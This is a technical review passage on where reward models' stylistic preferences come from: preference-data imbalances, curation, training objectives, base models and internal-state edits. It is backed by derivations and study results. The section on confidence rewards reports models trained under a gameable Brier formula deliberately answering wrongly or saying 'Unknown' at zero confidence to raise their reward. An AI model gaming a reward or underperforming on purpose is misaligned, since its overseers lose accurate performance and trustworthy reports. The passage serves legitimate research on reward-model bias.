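Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination of the reward by style. The correlations can't establish that because, like the length correlations on RewardBench 2, they come from natural responses pooled across prompts, without holding quality fixed. Text that looks typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better on average than text that looks typical of Llama-2-7B, an older model. Quality alone would then produce a positive correlation with Qwen's style and a negative one with Llama's, as in the three Skywork models. DeBERTa's positive correlation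 with Llama's style could reflect either a different style preference or a poorer ability to recognise good answers. A better test would be to rewrite the same answers in each language model's style and check that the content stayed the same.

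## What preference data teaches a reward model to favour

Reward models largely agree on some surface features, such as bold text and the phrase "I'm not entirely sure", and disagree on others, such as length and emojis. Part of this pattern may come from their preference data, because a model can learn to reward a feature that is more common in the chosen responses, even if annotators chose those responses for other reasons.

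### How an imbalance becomes a reward

Take 100 pairs in which only one of the two responses contains a list, and suppose annotators chose the response with the list in 65 of them. Suppose also that the reward model can see nothing about a response except whether it has a list, and adds $w$ points if it does. The chosen response then leads by $w$ in 65 pairs and trails by $w$ in 35, so the average Bradley–Terry loss is

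$$L(w) = 0.65\,\log(1 + e^{-w}) + 0.35\,\log(1 + e^{w}).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(w) - 0.65$. At $w = 0$ it is −0.15, so raising the reward for lists lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = 0.65$, which gives

$$w = \log\frac{65}{35} \approx 0.62.$$

The loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.647, but no term in the formula counteracts the change. If annotators had chosen the list in 35 pairs instead of 65, the same calculation would give a penalty of 0.62.

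If both responses in a pair have a list, or neither does, $w$ cancels out and the pair has no effect on it. A dataset can therefore set the sign of a preference only for features that vary within its pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, call preferences for such features the dataset's measurable preferences. They compared PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM takes its answers from 21 language models, and the answers to a prompt differ in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asks one language model for four answers with "diverse values", so its answers differ more in content and less in style.

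A moderate imbalance in the training data can produce a very high skew rate even if the model has learned the imbalance accurately, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, a reward of 0.62 for a list means that the model predicts a 65% chance that people prefer the response with the list. But in a counterfactual pair that differs only in the list, the version with the list scores 0.62 higher every time, so the skew rate is 100%. Real edits also change other things. If those side effects shift the difference in reward at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the skew rate is about 89%.

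### When annotators were choosing something else

Annotators can choose the answer with a list in 65 of 100 pairs without liking lists. Suppose they ignore lists and pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the answer with the list is better in 75 of the 100 pairs. They then choose the answer with the list in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the pairs.

The reward model's ability to recognise quality now decides what it learns. Let it also give $v$ points to whichever answer looks better to it. If it always recognises the better answer, it sees the list win 80% of the time when the list answer is better and 20% when it is worse. The best fit therefore requires

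$$w + v = \log 4, \qquad w - v = -\log 4,$$

so $w = 0$ and all the credit goes to quality. If it recognises the better answer only three times in four, the list wins 74% of the pairs in which the list answer looks better and 50% of the others. That gives $w + v = 1.05$ and $w - v = 0$.

| How often the model recognises the better answer | Reward for a list |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| Three times in four | 0.52 |
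| Never better than chance | 0.62 |

In this example, most of the reward for lists remains even when the reward model is fairly good at judging quality. Two reward models trained on identical labels could also learn different rewards if one is better at judging quality.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which responses containing the word "AI" tended to be better. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses to each prompt, and the best became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the chosen response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The response containing "AI" was therefore chosen in 99.7% of the pairs where only one response contained it.

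When two responses had similar content and differed mainly in the keyword "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. The reward models trained on its choices learned to favour the keyword instead. Hahm and colleagues wrote a pair of matched responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, one with frequent mentions of "AI" and one without, and measured how often each reward model scored the version with the keyword higher.

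| Model | Trained on the biased data? | Preferred the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | Yes | 76.9% |
| DPO (implicit reward) | Yes | 74.4% |
| InfoRM | Yes | 87.0% |
| WARM | Yes | 96.8% |
| RRM | Yes | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | No | 24.2% |
| SARM | No | 13.8% |
| URM | No | 12.9% |
| QRM | No | 30.3% |

InfoRM, WARM and RRM use methods meant to make reward models more robust, but they still favoured the version with the keyword. The four outside models all preferred the version without it, so the keyword did not make the text itself more appealing. The training data most likely explains why the two groups had opposite preferences.

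The ordinary model attributed most of the imbalance to quality. If the keyword had been its only input, the imbalance would have led to a reward of $\log(41.21/0.12)$, or about 5.8 points. In the matched pairs, the keyword raised its reward by an average of only 0.61, though limited training may also have kept this figure small. The increase was still enough to make the model prefer responses with the keyword, while its labeller preferred those without it. Asking annotators whether they like a feature, or testing them on matched pairs, therefore may not reveal what a model will learn from their choices between ordinary responses.

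### Lists, jargon and length in one dataset

An imbalance of 99.7% is extreme, and Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for milder ones in the data used to train real reward models. They examined five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3. All four were trained on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, a much smaller predecessor of the data used to train the three Skywork models in the panel of five.

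The researchers labelled the features in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. For structure and jargon, they report how often a response with the feature was preferred to one without it.

| Feature | Wins in mixed training pairs | Reward models' skew rate | Human skew rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the models' |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | Not reported | 60.1% | 33.7% |

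Structure fits the account above well. A 65.5% win rate would give lists a reward of 0.64, which could easily lead to a skew rate near 90% on edited pairs. People who judged the edited pairs also chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so the high skew rate isn't evidence that the models exaggerated a mild human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when everything else stays the same, whereas natural pairs differ in many other ways.

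Jargon is an exception, because the training labels slightly favoured it while the reward models were close to neutral and people clearly disliked it. The lean in the labels could be chance. If the two answers differed in jargon in 500 of the 2,500 pairs, sampling error would be about 4.4 points either way. Or it could arise because the labels favoured knowledgeable answers, which tend to use technical terms. The edits added jargon to answers to ordinary questions, where it does not signal more knowledge. Although the models were close to neutral overall, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with about 49% expected from two unrelated sets of choices with the same overall rates.

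The preference for longer answers is even harder to explain by the training labels. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the labels, with people's votes on the edited pairs and with the reward models' choices on the same pairs. For length, the correlations with the labels and with people's votes were close, and people usually voted for the shorter version. This gives little reason to think that the labels taught these models to favour longer answers, although the sample covers only about 3% of the collection.

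Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Both averages come from edited pairs, so they show that people and the models responded differently to these features, but not that the training data caused the difference. The averages also combine features on which people and the models agreed, such as structure, with features on which they did not. The paper averages its main results over the four reward models, so it does not show whether models trained on the same data always favour the same direction.

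The same tests suggest that the choice of labeller matters. Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose between versions of answers to 100 opinionated questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They preferred the version that flattered the user in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. If the training pairs differed only in flattery, a reward model trained on the choices of a judge that preferred the flattering version 80% of the time would learn to score that version $\log 4$, or about 1.39, higher. One trained on the human votes would learn to score both versions equally. Natural pairs also differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect.

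### What annotators did with confident language

The near agreement on hedging among reward models could come from a shared habit among annotators. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues looked for such a habit by searching for hedges and emphatic phrases in the four datasets used to train OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
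| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Annotators showed a bias against hedged text but none in favour of emphatic text. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. Emphatic wording was also slightly less common in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

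These imbalances are small. About 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, compared with the 50% expected if hedging made no difference. If "9% less often" means a split of 45.5% to 54.5%, the penalty for hedging alone would be about 0.18 points. Based on these figures, hedged and emphatic wording would probably receive similar penalties relative to plain text, yet the DeBERTa model scores hedged openers well below emphatic ones. The overall imbalance can't explain that gap, so the model may have learned it from other features that tend to accompany hedges in these datasets.

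Movva and colleagues provide a clue about what that might be. They wanted to find out what people prefer in a dataset without choosing the features in advance, and did so in three steps:

1. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four per pair.
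2. GPT-5 described each feature in words after seeing five pairs in which it was strong. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature's values.
3. A regression estimated how each feature related to people's choices.

If $z$ is the difference in a feature between responses A and B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, the regression is

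$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

The term for word count keeps the effect of length from being attributed to features that appear in longer responses. The researchers report A's win rate when A has more of the feature than B, minus A's win rate when B has more. Since the order of the responses is random, a difference of −14 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other response 57%.

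They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Several of the features they found concern confidence.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
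| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The HH-RLHF feature covers both responses that express doubt without answering and responses that give an answer with some doubt. An annotator might reject "I'm not sure what you mean" because it doesn't help, but have no objection to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Both contain the same words of doubt, so a reward model can lower its loss on the first kind of response by penalising those words everywhere. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on this dataset may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. The DeBERTa model's training data includes HH-RLHF, so the dataset is a plausible source of that model's hedging penalty, but nobody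 has tested this by retraining the model without those pairs.

PRISM's annotators, who talked to the models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, liked a neutral tone and answers that presented several viewpoints. They disliked answers that took a firm side, and disliked a refusal to take any position even more. Reddit users, who mostly wanted advice, favoured definitive answers. A reward model trained only on PRISM and one trained only on Reddit could therefore learn opposite preferences about firm statements, although the features in the two datasets are not identical.

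### Features that datasets reward in opposite directions

Movva and colleagues compared five preference datasets on the same 12 general features. For 10,000 pairs of responses from each dataset, an LLM judge marked which response showed more of each feature. Several features were favoured in some datasets and disfavoured in others. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

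Preferences for formatting were more consistent, with most of the datasets favouring structured responses over plain paragraphs. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, and in Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. This resembles the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, where the models agreed more on bold text and lists than on emojis. The similarity suggests that preference data may explain the models' agreement, but these datasets were not their only training data.

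Developers often mix several datasets, and the proportions can determine whether a reward model rewards or penalises a feature. Suppose that, in pairs where only one response contains a joke, that response wins 54% of the time in one dataset and 46% in another. With equal numbers of such pairs, the overall rate is 50% and a single reward for jokes would be zero. With three times as many from the first dataset, the rate is 52% and the reward is slightly positive, while reversing the ratio makes it slightly negative.

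A reward model also receives the prompt, so it could learn to reward jokes in casual conversations and penalise them elsewhere. Adding the prompt improved Movva and colleagues' own predictions only a little. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, predictions from embeddings of the responses alone scored 0.717 on average, and adding terms that let preferences vary with the prompt raised this to 0.726. The gain was larger for HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. These simple predictors may miss dependence on the prompt that a full reward model would learn.

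A reward model that ignores the prompt can apply a preference to questions where it doesn't belong. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were not obviously hostile to the subject, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it. The same could happen with hedging if annotators penalise needless doubt on easy questions and the model applies the penalty to hard ones.

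An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. The preference for bullet points over paragraphs in Community Alignment was strong overall, but it varied more from person to person than any other preference. Movva and colleagues modelled each annotator's coefficient for paragraphs as a draw from a normal distribution with mean −0.37 and standard deviation 0.42. They estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A standard reward model gets no information about who is reading, so it scores responses for those people by the majority's preference.

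All of these are correlations between features and choices. An experiment with Chatbot Arena data gives stronger evidence that the labels determine whether a model learns to favour or penalise a feature. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate in that data by 31 points, and the refused requests were often toxic. A reward model trained on the data chose the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error. The relabelled pairs were a small share of the data, which came from two releases that held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

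### General rules and memorised exceptions

Preference data always contains exceptions to its general patterns, such as short answers that are chosen even though longer ones usually win. A reward model can fit these exceptions by learning when a short answer is better, or by memorising the individual pairs while keeping a general rule that longer is better. Its accuracy on the training pairs could be the same either way, but its preference for longer or shorter answers would differ on new responses.

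Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two possibilities by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the models gave to the correct choice:

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

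Suppose the chosen answer is a single word and the rejected one is three paragraphs long. If models trained on this pair give the chosen answer a probability of 0.8 and models that weren't give it 0.3, memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The 0.3 also shows that what models learn from other pairs leads them to prefer the rejected answer here. If both probabilities were 0.9, models would get the pair right without training on it.

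The researchers did this for PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs), using reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B. They then measured 84 features of each response and fitted a small neural network to find which features were associated with memorisation. The models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, but had to memorise the pair when the chosen response was shorter or simpler. In a separate analysis of PRISM, the pairs that the models memorised most had brief chosen responses, some only one word long, while the pairs they got right whether or not they had seen them had long, neutral responses that did what the user asked.

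Similarly, the models handled new pairs well when the chosen response complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers and comments by the language model about itself were also associated with more memorisation. Disclaimers differ from hedges, but this result is consistent with a model learning a general rule against cautious wording and memorising the cases in which people preferred caution as exceptions. A developer who checked such a model only on its training pairs would see it reward caution where people preferred it, and could miss that it penalises caution in new responses.

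The reward models also learned how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of their performance was which language model had written a response. The reward models favoured the typical output of particular language models, mostly the ones that people also preferred, and had to memorise the pairs in which a less popular model won. This is one way a reward model could come to favour text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, as all five models in the panel do. Community Alignment can't teach such a preference because all the answers to a prompt come from the same language model. In that dataset, the reward models memorised pairs from a group of less educated users, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

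The models most strongly memorised pairs in which people clearly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a model should be able to get easy pairs right without memorising them, leaving more capacity for pairs where the preference is weak. The Bradley–Terry loss may explain this, because a model can keep lowering it by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. For PRISM, the result may partly reflect the training method, which used the strength of each preference directly. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models could learn the strength of a preference only from different users' choices.

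The memorisation estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The links between memorisation and features such as length are only correlations, since longer chosen responses may also be better. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions, so the pattern is not limited to the billion-parameter model.

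## How curation, training objectives and base models change the direction

Annotators' choices only partly determine which answers a reward model scores highly. Developers also filter the data, choose a training objective, start from a particular base model and sometimes correct the finished model. Researchers have tested the effects of most of these steps by experiment, but the link between filtering and the newer models' lower scores for long answers is still an inference.

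### Curation against verbosity

DeBERTa was the only one of the five models to reward verbose maths solutions. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of the four newer models curated their data to remove a preference for verbosity, and infer that such efforts "can introduce a length bias in the opposite direction". However, Fein and colleagues did not train a model with and without the curation, and DeBERTa also differs from the newer models in other ways.

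The inference is plausible, because balancing a dataset can create a penalty where there was no preference before. Suppose annotators ignore length and pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the longer answer is the better one in 60 of 100 pairs. The longer answer then wins 48 + 8 = 56 pairs. A reward model that always recognises the better answer attributes all these wins to quality and learns no preference about length. Now suppose a developer mistakes the 56–44 split for length bias and discards 12 of the longer answers' wins at random. This multiplies the odds of a longer answer winning by 44/56, whether or not it is the better answer. The best-fitting reward for length becomes

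$$\log\frac{44}{56} \approx -0.24.$$

Long and short answers now win equally often, but a model trained on these pairs penalises length.

Curation may change whether a reward model favors long or short answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the curators of the Skywork-Reward-V2 data selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, but those totals don't show how the selection changed the balance between long and short answers.

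Skywork's earlier data offers some support for the inference. Four reward models trained on it usually preferred the longer of two edited answers, whereas the three V2 models penalise verbose maths solutions. However, the V2 data is also more than 300 times larger, and the two tests used different questions and edits. Training the same base model once on the whole pool and once on the selected pairs would be a much better test.

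### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately changed the training data, using a method called counterfactual data augmentation, and measured the result. They labelled the chosen and rejected responses in the earlier Skywork collection for a feature such as jargon. Where neither response in a pair had the feature, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected one to add it, and the rewrite replaced the original rejected response in a new training pair. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with examples from Chatbot Arena to limit the shift in the data.

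The average miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Two features got worse, even though the averages improved.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
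| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Before retraining, the models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. Retraining lowered both preferences anyway, because the new training pairs had these features only in the rejected response. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, although the miscalibration rates don't show whether either preference reversed.

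How far the reward falls depends on the number of added pairs. In the earlier example, a list won 65 of 100 pairs, so its reward was $\log(65/35)$, or about 0.62. Adding 30 pairs in which the list loses brings the reward to zero, and adding 65 brings it to $\log(65/100)$, or about −0.43. The real effect is weaker, because annotators had already rejected the response before GPT-4o rewrote it, so the reward model can attribute part of the loss to poor quality. To match human preferences on structure, a developer would need new pairs in which the structured version sometimes wins and sometimes loses, winning about as often as people choose it.

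### An objective that ties confidence to quality

The edited pairs push a preference in one direction for every answer. For confidence, the right direction depends on the answer: a good reward model should favour high confidence when an answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. Leng and colleagues designed a training loss for this purpose. They took existing reward models and fine-tuned them on pairs in which both the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ appeared with a high confidence score $h$ and with a low one $l$. For each pair, the loss is

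$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h) - r(y_c,l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l) - r(y_r,h)\big).$$

The first term falls when the model rewards high confidence on the chosen response, and the second falls when it rewards low confidence on the rejected one. Suppose a model adds $k$ points for high confidence on both responses. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-k}) + \log(1+e^{k})$, which is lowest at $k = 0$, where it equals 1.39. The model can get below 1.39 only by treating the two responses differently. If it adds a point for high confidence on the chosen response and deducts a point for high confidence on the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

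Leng and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, which had preferred high confidence scores on rejected responses. Afterwards, the model preferred low scores on them and ranked ordinary pairs about as well as before. A weakness is that a "chosen" response is better than the alternative but may still be wrong, so when both answers are wrong, the loss still trains the model to reward high confidence on the better one.

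Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during reinforcement learning. The system removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

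If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets 4.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.2. The formula therefore rewards confidence when an answer's score $\hat r$ is above the average $\bar r$ and penalises it when the score is below. But reward offsets between prompts are arbitrary, so a correct answer can fall below the average because answers to its prompt tend to get low rewards. The formula would then penalise justified confidence.

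Leng and colleagues tested both methods by training language models and measuring their expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The table gives results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Dataset | Standard training | Calibrated reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
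| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Accuracy stayed within about two points of standard training on all four. Both methods reduced the error, but the models remained overconfident. On GSM8K, they answered only 10–12% of questions correctly without written reasoning, and their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by more than 80 points.

### Confidence rewards that cannot be gamed

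Where a program can check the answer, a developer can set the reward for confidence by formula instead of learning it from preferences. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study formulas that pay $f(c)$ for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for an incorrect one. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

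$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

Tan and colleagues say a formula cannot be gamed if it meets three conditions. Confidence must raise the reward for a correct answer and lower it for an incorrect one. The expected reward must be highest when the model states its true chance of being right, $c = p$. And that highest reward must rise with $p$, so that the model never gains by giving a worse answer on purpose. They prove that a slightly weaker version of these conditions holds exactly when

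$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \leq 0$$

at every level of confidence, and a correct answer earns at least as much as an incorrect one when confidence is close to zero.

One family of formulas, based on the Brier score for forecasts, shows why the last condition matters:

$$f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -kc^2.$$

Both ratios equal $-2k$, so the reward favors honest confidence for any positive $k$. An honest model's expected reward is $p - kp(1-p)$. With $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. With $k = 2$ it is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p is between zero and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero gets a reward of about zero, so with $k = 2$ the model does better by deliberately giving wrong answers to questions it would probably get wrong anyway.

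Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with each formula. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions, which require reasoning over several sources, after the researchers removed two sources at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With $k = 2$, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones. On the maths dataset DeepMath-103K, it fell almost to zero, and some models trained with formulas of this kind replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the same formula did little harm on BigMath, another maths dataset, so models do not always exploit the incentive.

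Formulas that cannot be gamed can still penalise one kind of error more than another. With the Brier formula and $k = 1$, claiming confidence $c$ when the true chance of being correct is $p$ lowers the expected score by $(c-p)^2$, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size are penalised equally. Another formula gives $c$ points for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for an incorrect one. If the true chance is 50%, claiming 90% lowers the expected score by 0.40 points, while claiming 10% lowers it by only 0.11. In training, formulas that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The loss of accuracy varied. Training with the second formula reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when training rewarded correctness alone, even though the formula gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

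These experiments show that when the correct answers are known, a developer can control whether the reward favors or penalizes confidence. They are not direct evidence about learned reward models, which developers use mainly when there are no known answers to check against.

### The same data on different base models

The three Skywork-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but not a base model, all penalise hedging and verbose maths solutions, though by different amounts. The AllenAI model has nearly the same base as Skywork-Llama-8B but was trained with a different pipeline, and it lost more than three times as much accuracy on verbose answers. This suggests the pipeline affects the response to length more than the base model does, but accuracy losses only roughly indicate the size of a penalty.

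Wang and colleagues trained reward models from four base models on the same data, the earlier Skywork collection, and tested them on RM-Bench, which has three versions of every answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the richer style in "easy" comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in "hard" ones. In "normal" comparisons, the styles match. If the correct answer scores $d$ points higher when styles match and the richer style adds $s$ points, the model picks correctly when $d + s > 0$ on easy comparisons and when $d - s > 0$ on hard ones. Higher accuracy on easy comparisons than on hard ones therefore indicates a preference for the richer style.

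| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% | 44.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% | 39.6 |

All four models favour the richer style by similar amounts. With this data, changing the base model had little effect on the direction or size of the preference. The result covers only two families of base model and doesn't separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

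Other preferences depend more on the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Its method scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. A 2025 study using the same method found that differences in base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much pairs of reward models disagreed in ranking the tokens. Among one-word answers for "the greatest thing ever", a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

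The 2026 paper tests this more systematically with 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the models were responding to the words' meanings and not just their frequency. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

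Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the base models before any reward training. They treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, as in direct preference optimisation. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token, the raw reward is $\log(q/p)$. This can be huge for a token that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

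$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a raw reward of 6.9 but a weighted reward of only 0.000003. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" across all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. To test the effect of reward training, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings, varying the source and amount of preference data. The difference between the two families persisted, which is experimental evidence that reward models inherit it from their base models.

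These preferences mostly concern values rather than length or hedging, but one involves formatting. When Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" question, the token Gemma favoured most relative to Llama was the pair of asterisks that opens bold text, ahead of "Love". A Gemma-based reward model might inherit a preference for bold text in the same way. The Gemma models' slightly larger style gaps on RM-Bench are consistent with this, but a difference of a few points could easily have another cause.

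### Removing a direction from a finished model

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model can edit its internal state instead. Fein and colleagues used null-space projection, the correction described earlier for length, which removes the part of each internal state $h$ that lies along a feature's direction $p$. For several features at once, with the directions adjusted to be at right angles to one another, the formula is

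$$h' = h - \alpha\sum_k (p_k^\top h)\,p_k.$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines whether the projection shrinks or reverses the difference in mean reward between responses with and without the feature. The vector $p$ points from the average internal state of responses without the feature to the average state of those with it. When the reward is a linear function of the internal state, as in most reward models, the projection therefore multiplies the difference by $1 - \alpha$. A strength of 1 removes the difference, and a strength of 1.5 reverses it and halves its size.

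Fein and colleagues built $p$ for hedging from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and used a strength of 1. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged, and how often it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy lost, before (points) | Accuracy lost, after (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred, before | Hedged wrong answer preferred, after |
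|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

This is direct experimental evidence that one direction in the internal state accounts for most of the hedging penalty. DeBERTa's figure of −3.6 is a small overcorrection, because hedging the correct answer now makes the model more likely to pick it. The skew rates in the last column range from 47.1% to 82.9%, even though the method aims for a mean difference of zero. This can happen because a skew rate can be far from 50% when the mean is zero, and because the test questions were not the ones used to find the direction.

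The corrected models came closer to the desired ranking. When they ranked the plain answers correctly, they preferred the plain version of the correct answer in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. When they ranked those answers wrongly, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20. Some of this difference may come from the selection effect described earlier.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, but the scale of the rewards changed. In one of the Skywork models, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.22 to 5.23 points. With the same KL weight, reinforcement learning against the corrected model would therefore change the language model much less. A developer who compared the original and corrected reward models without adjusting the weight could mistake the effects of weaker training for a successful correction.

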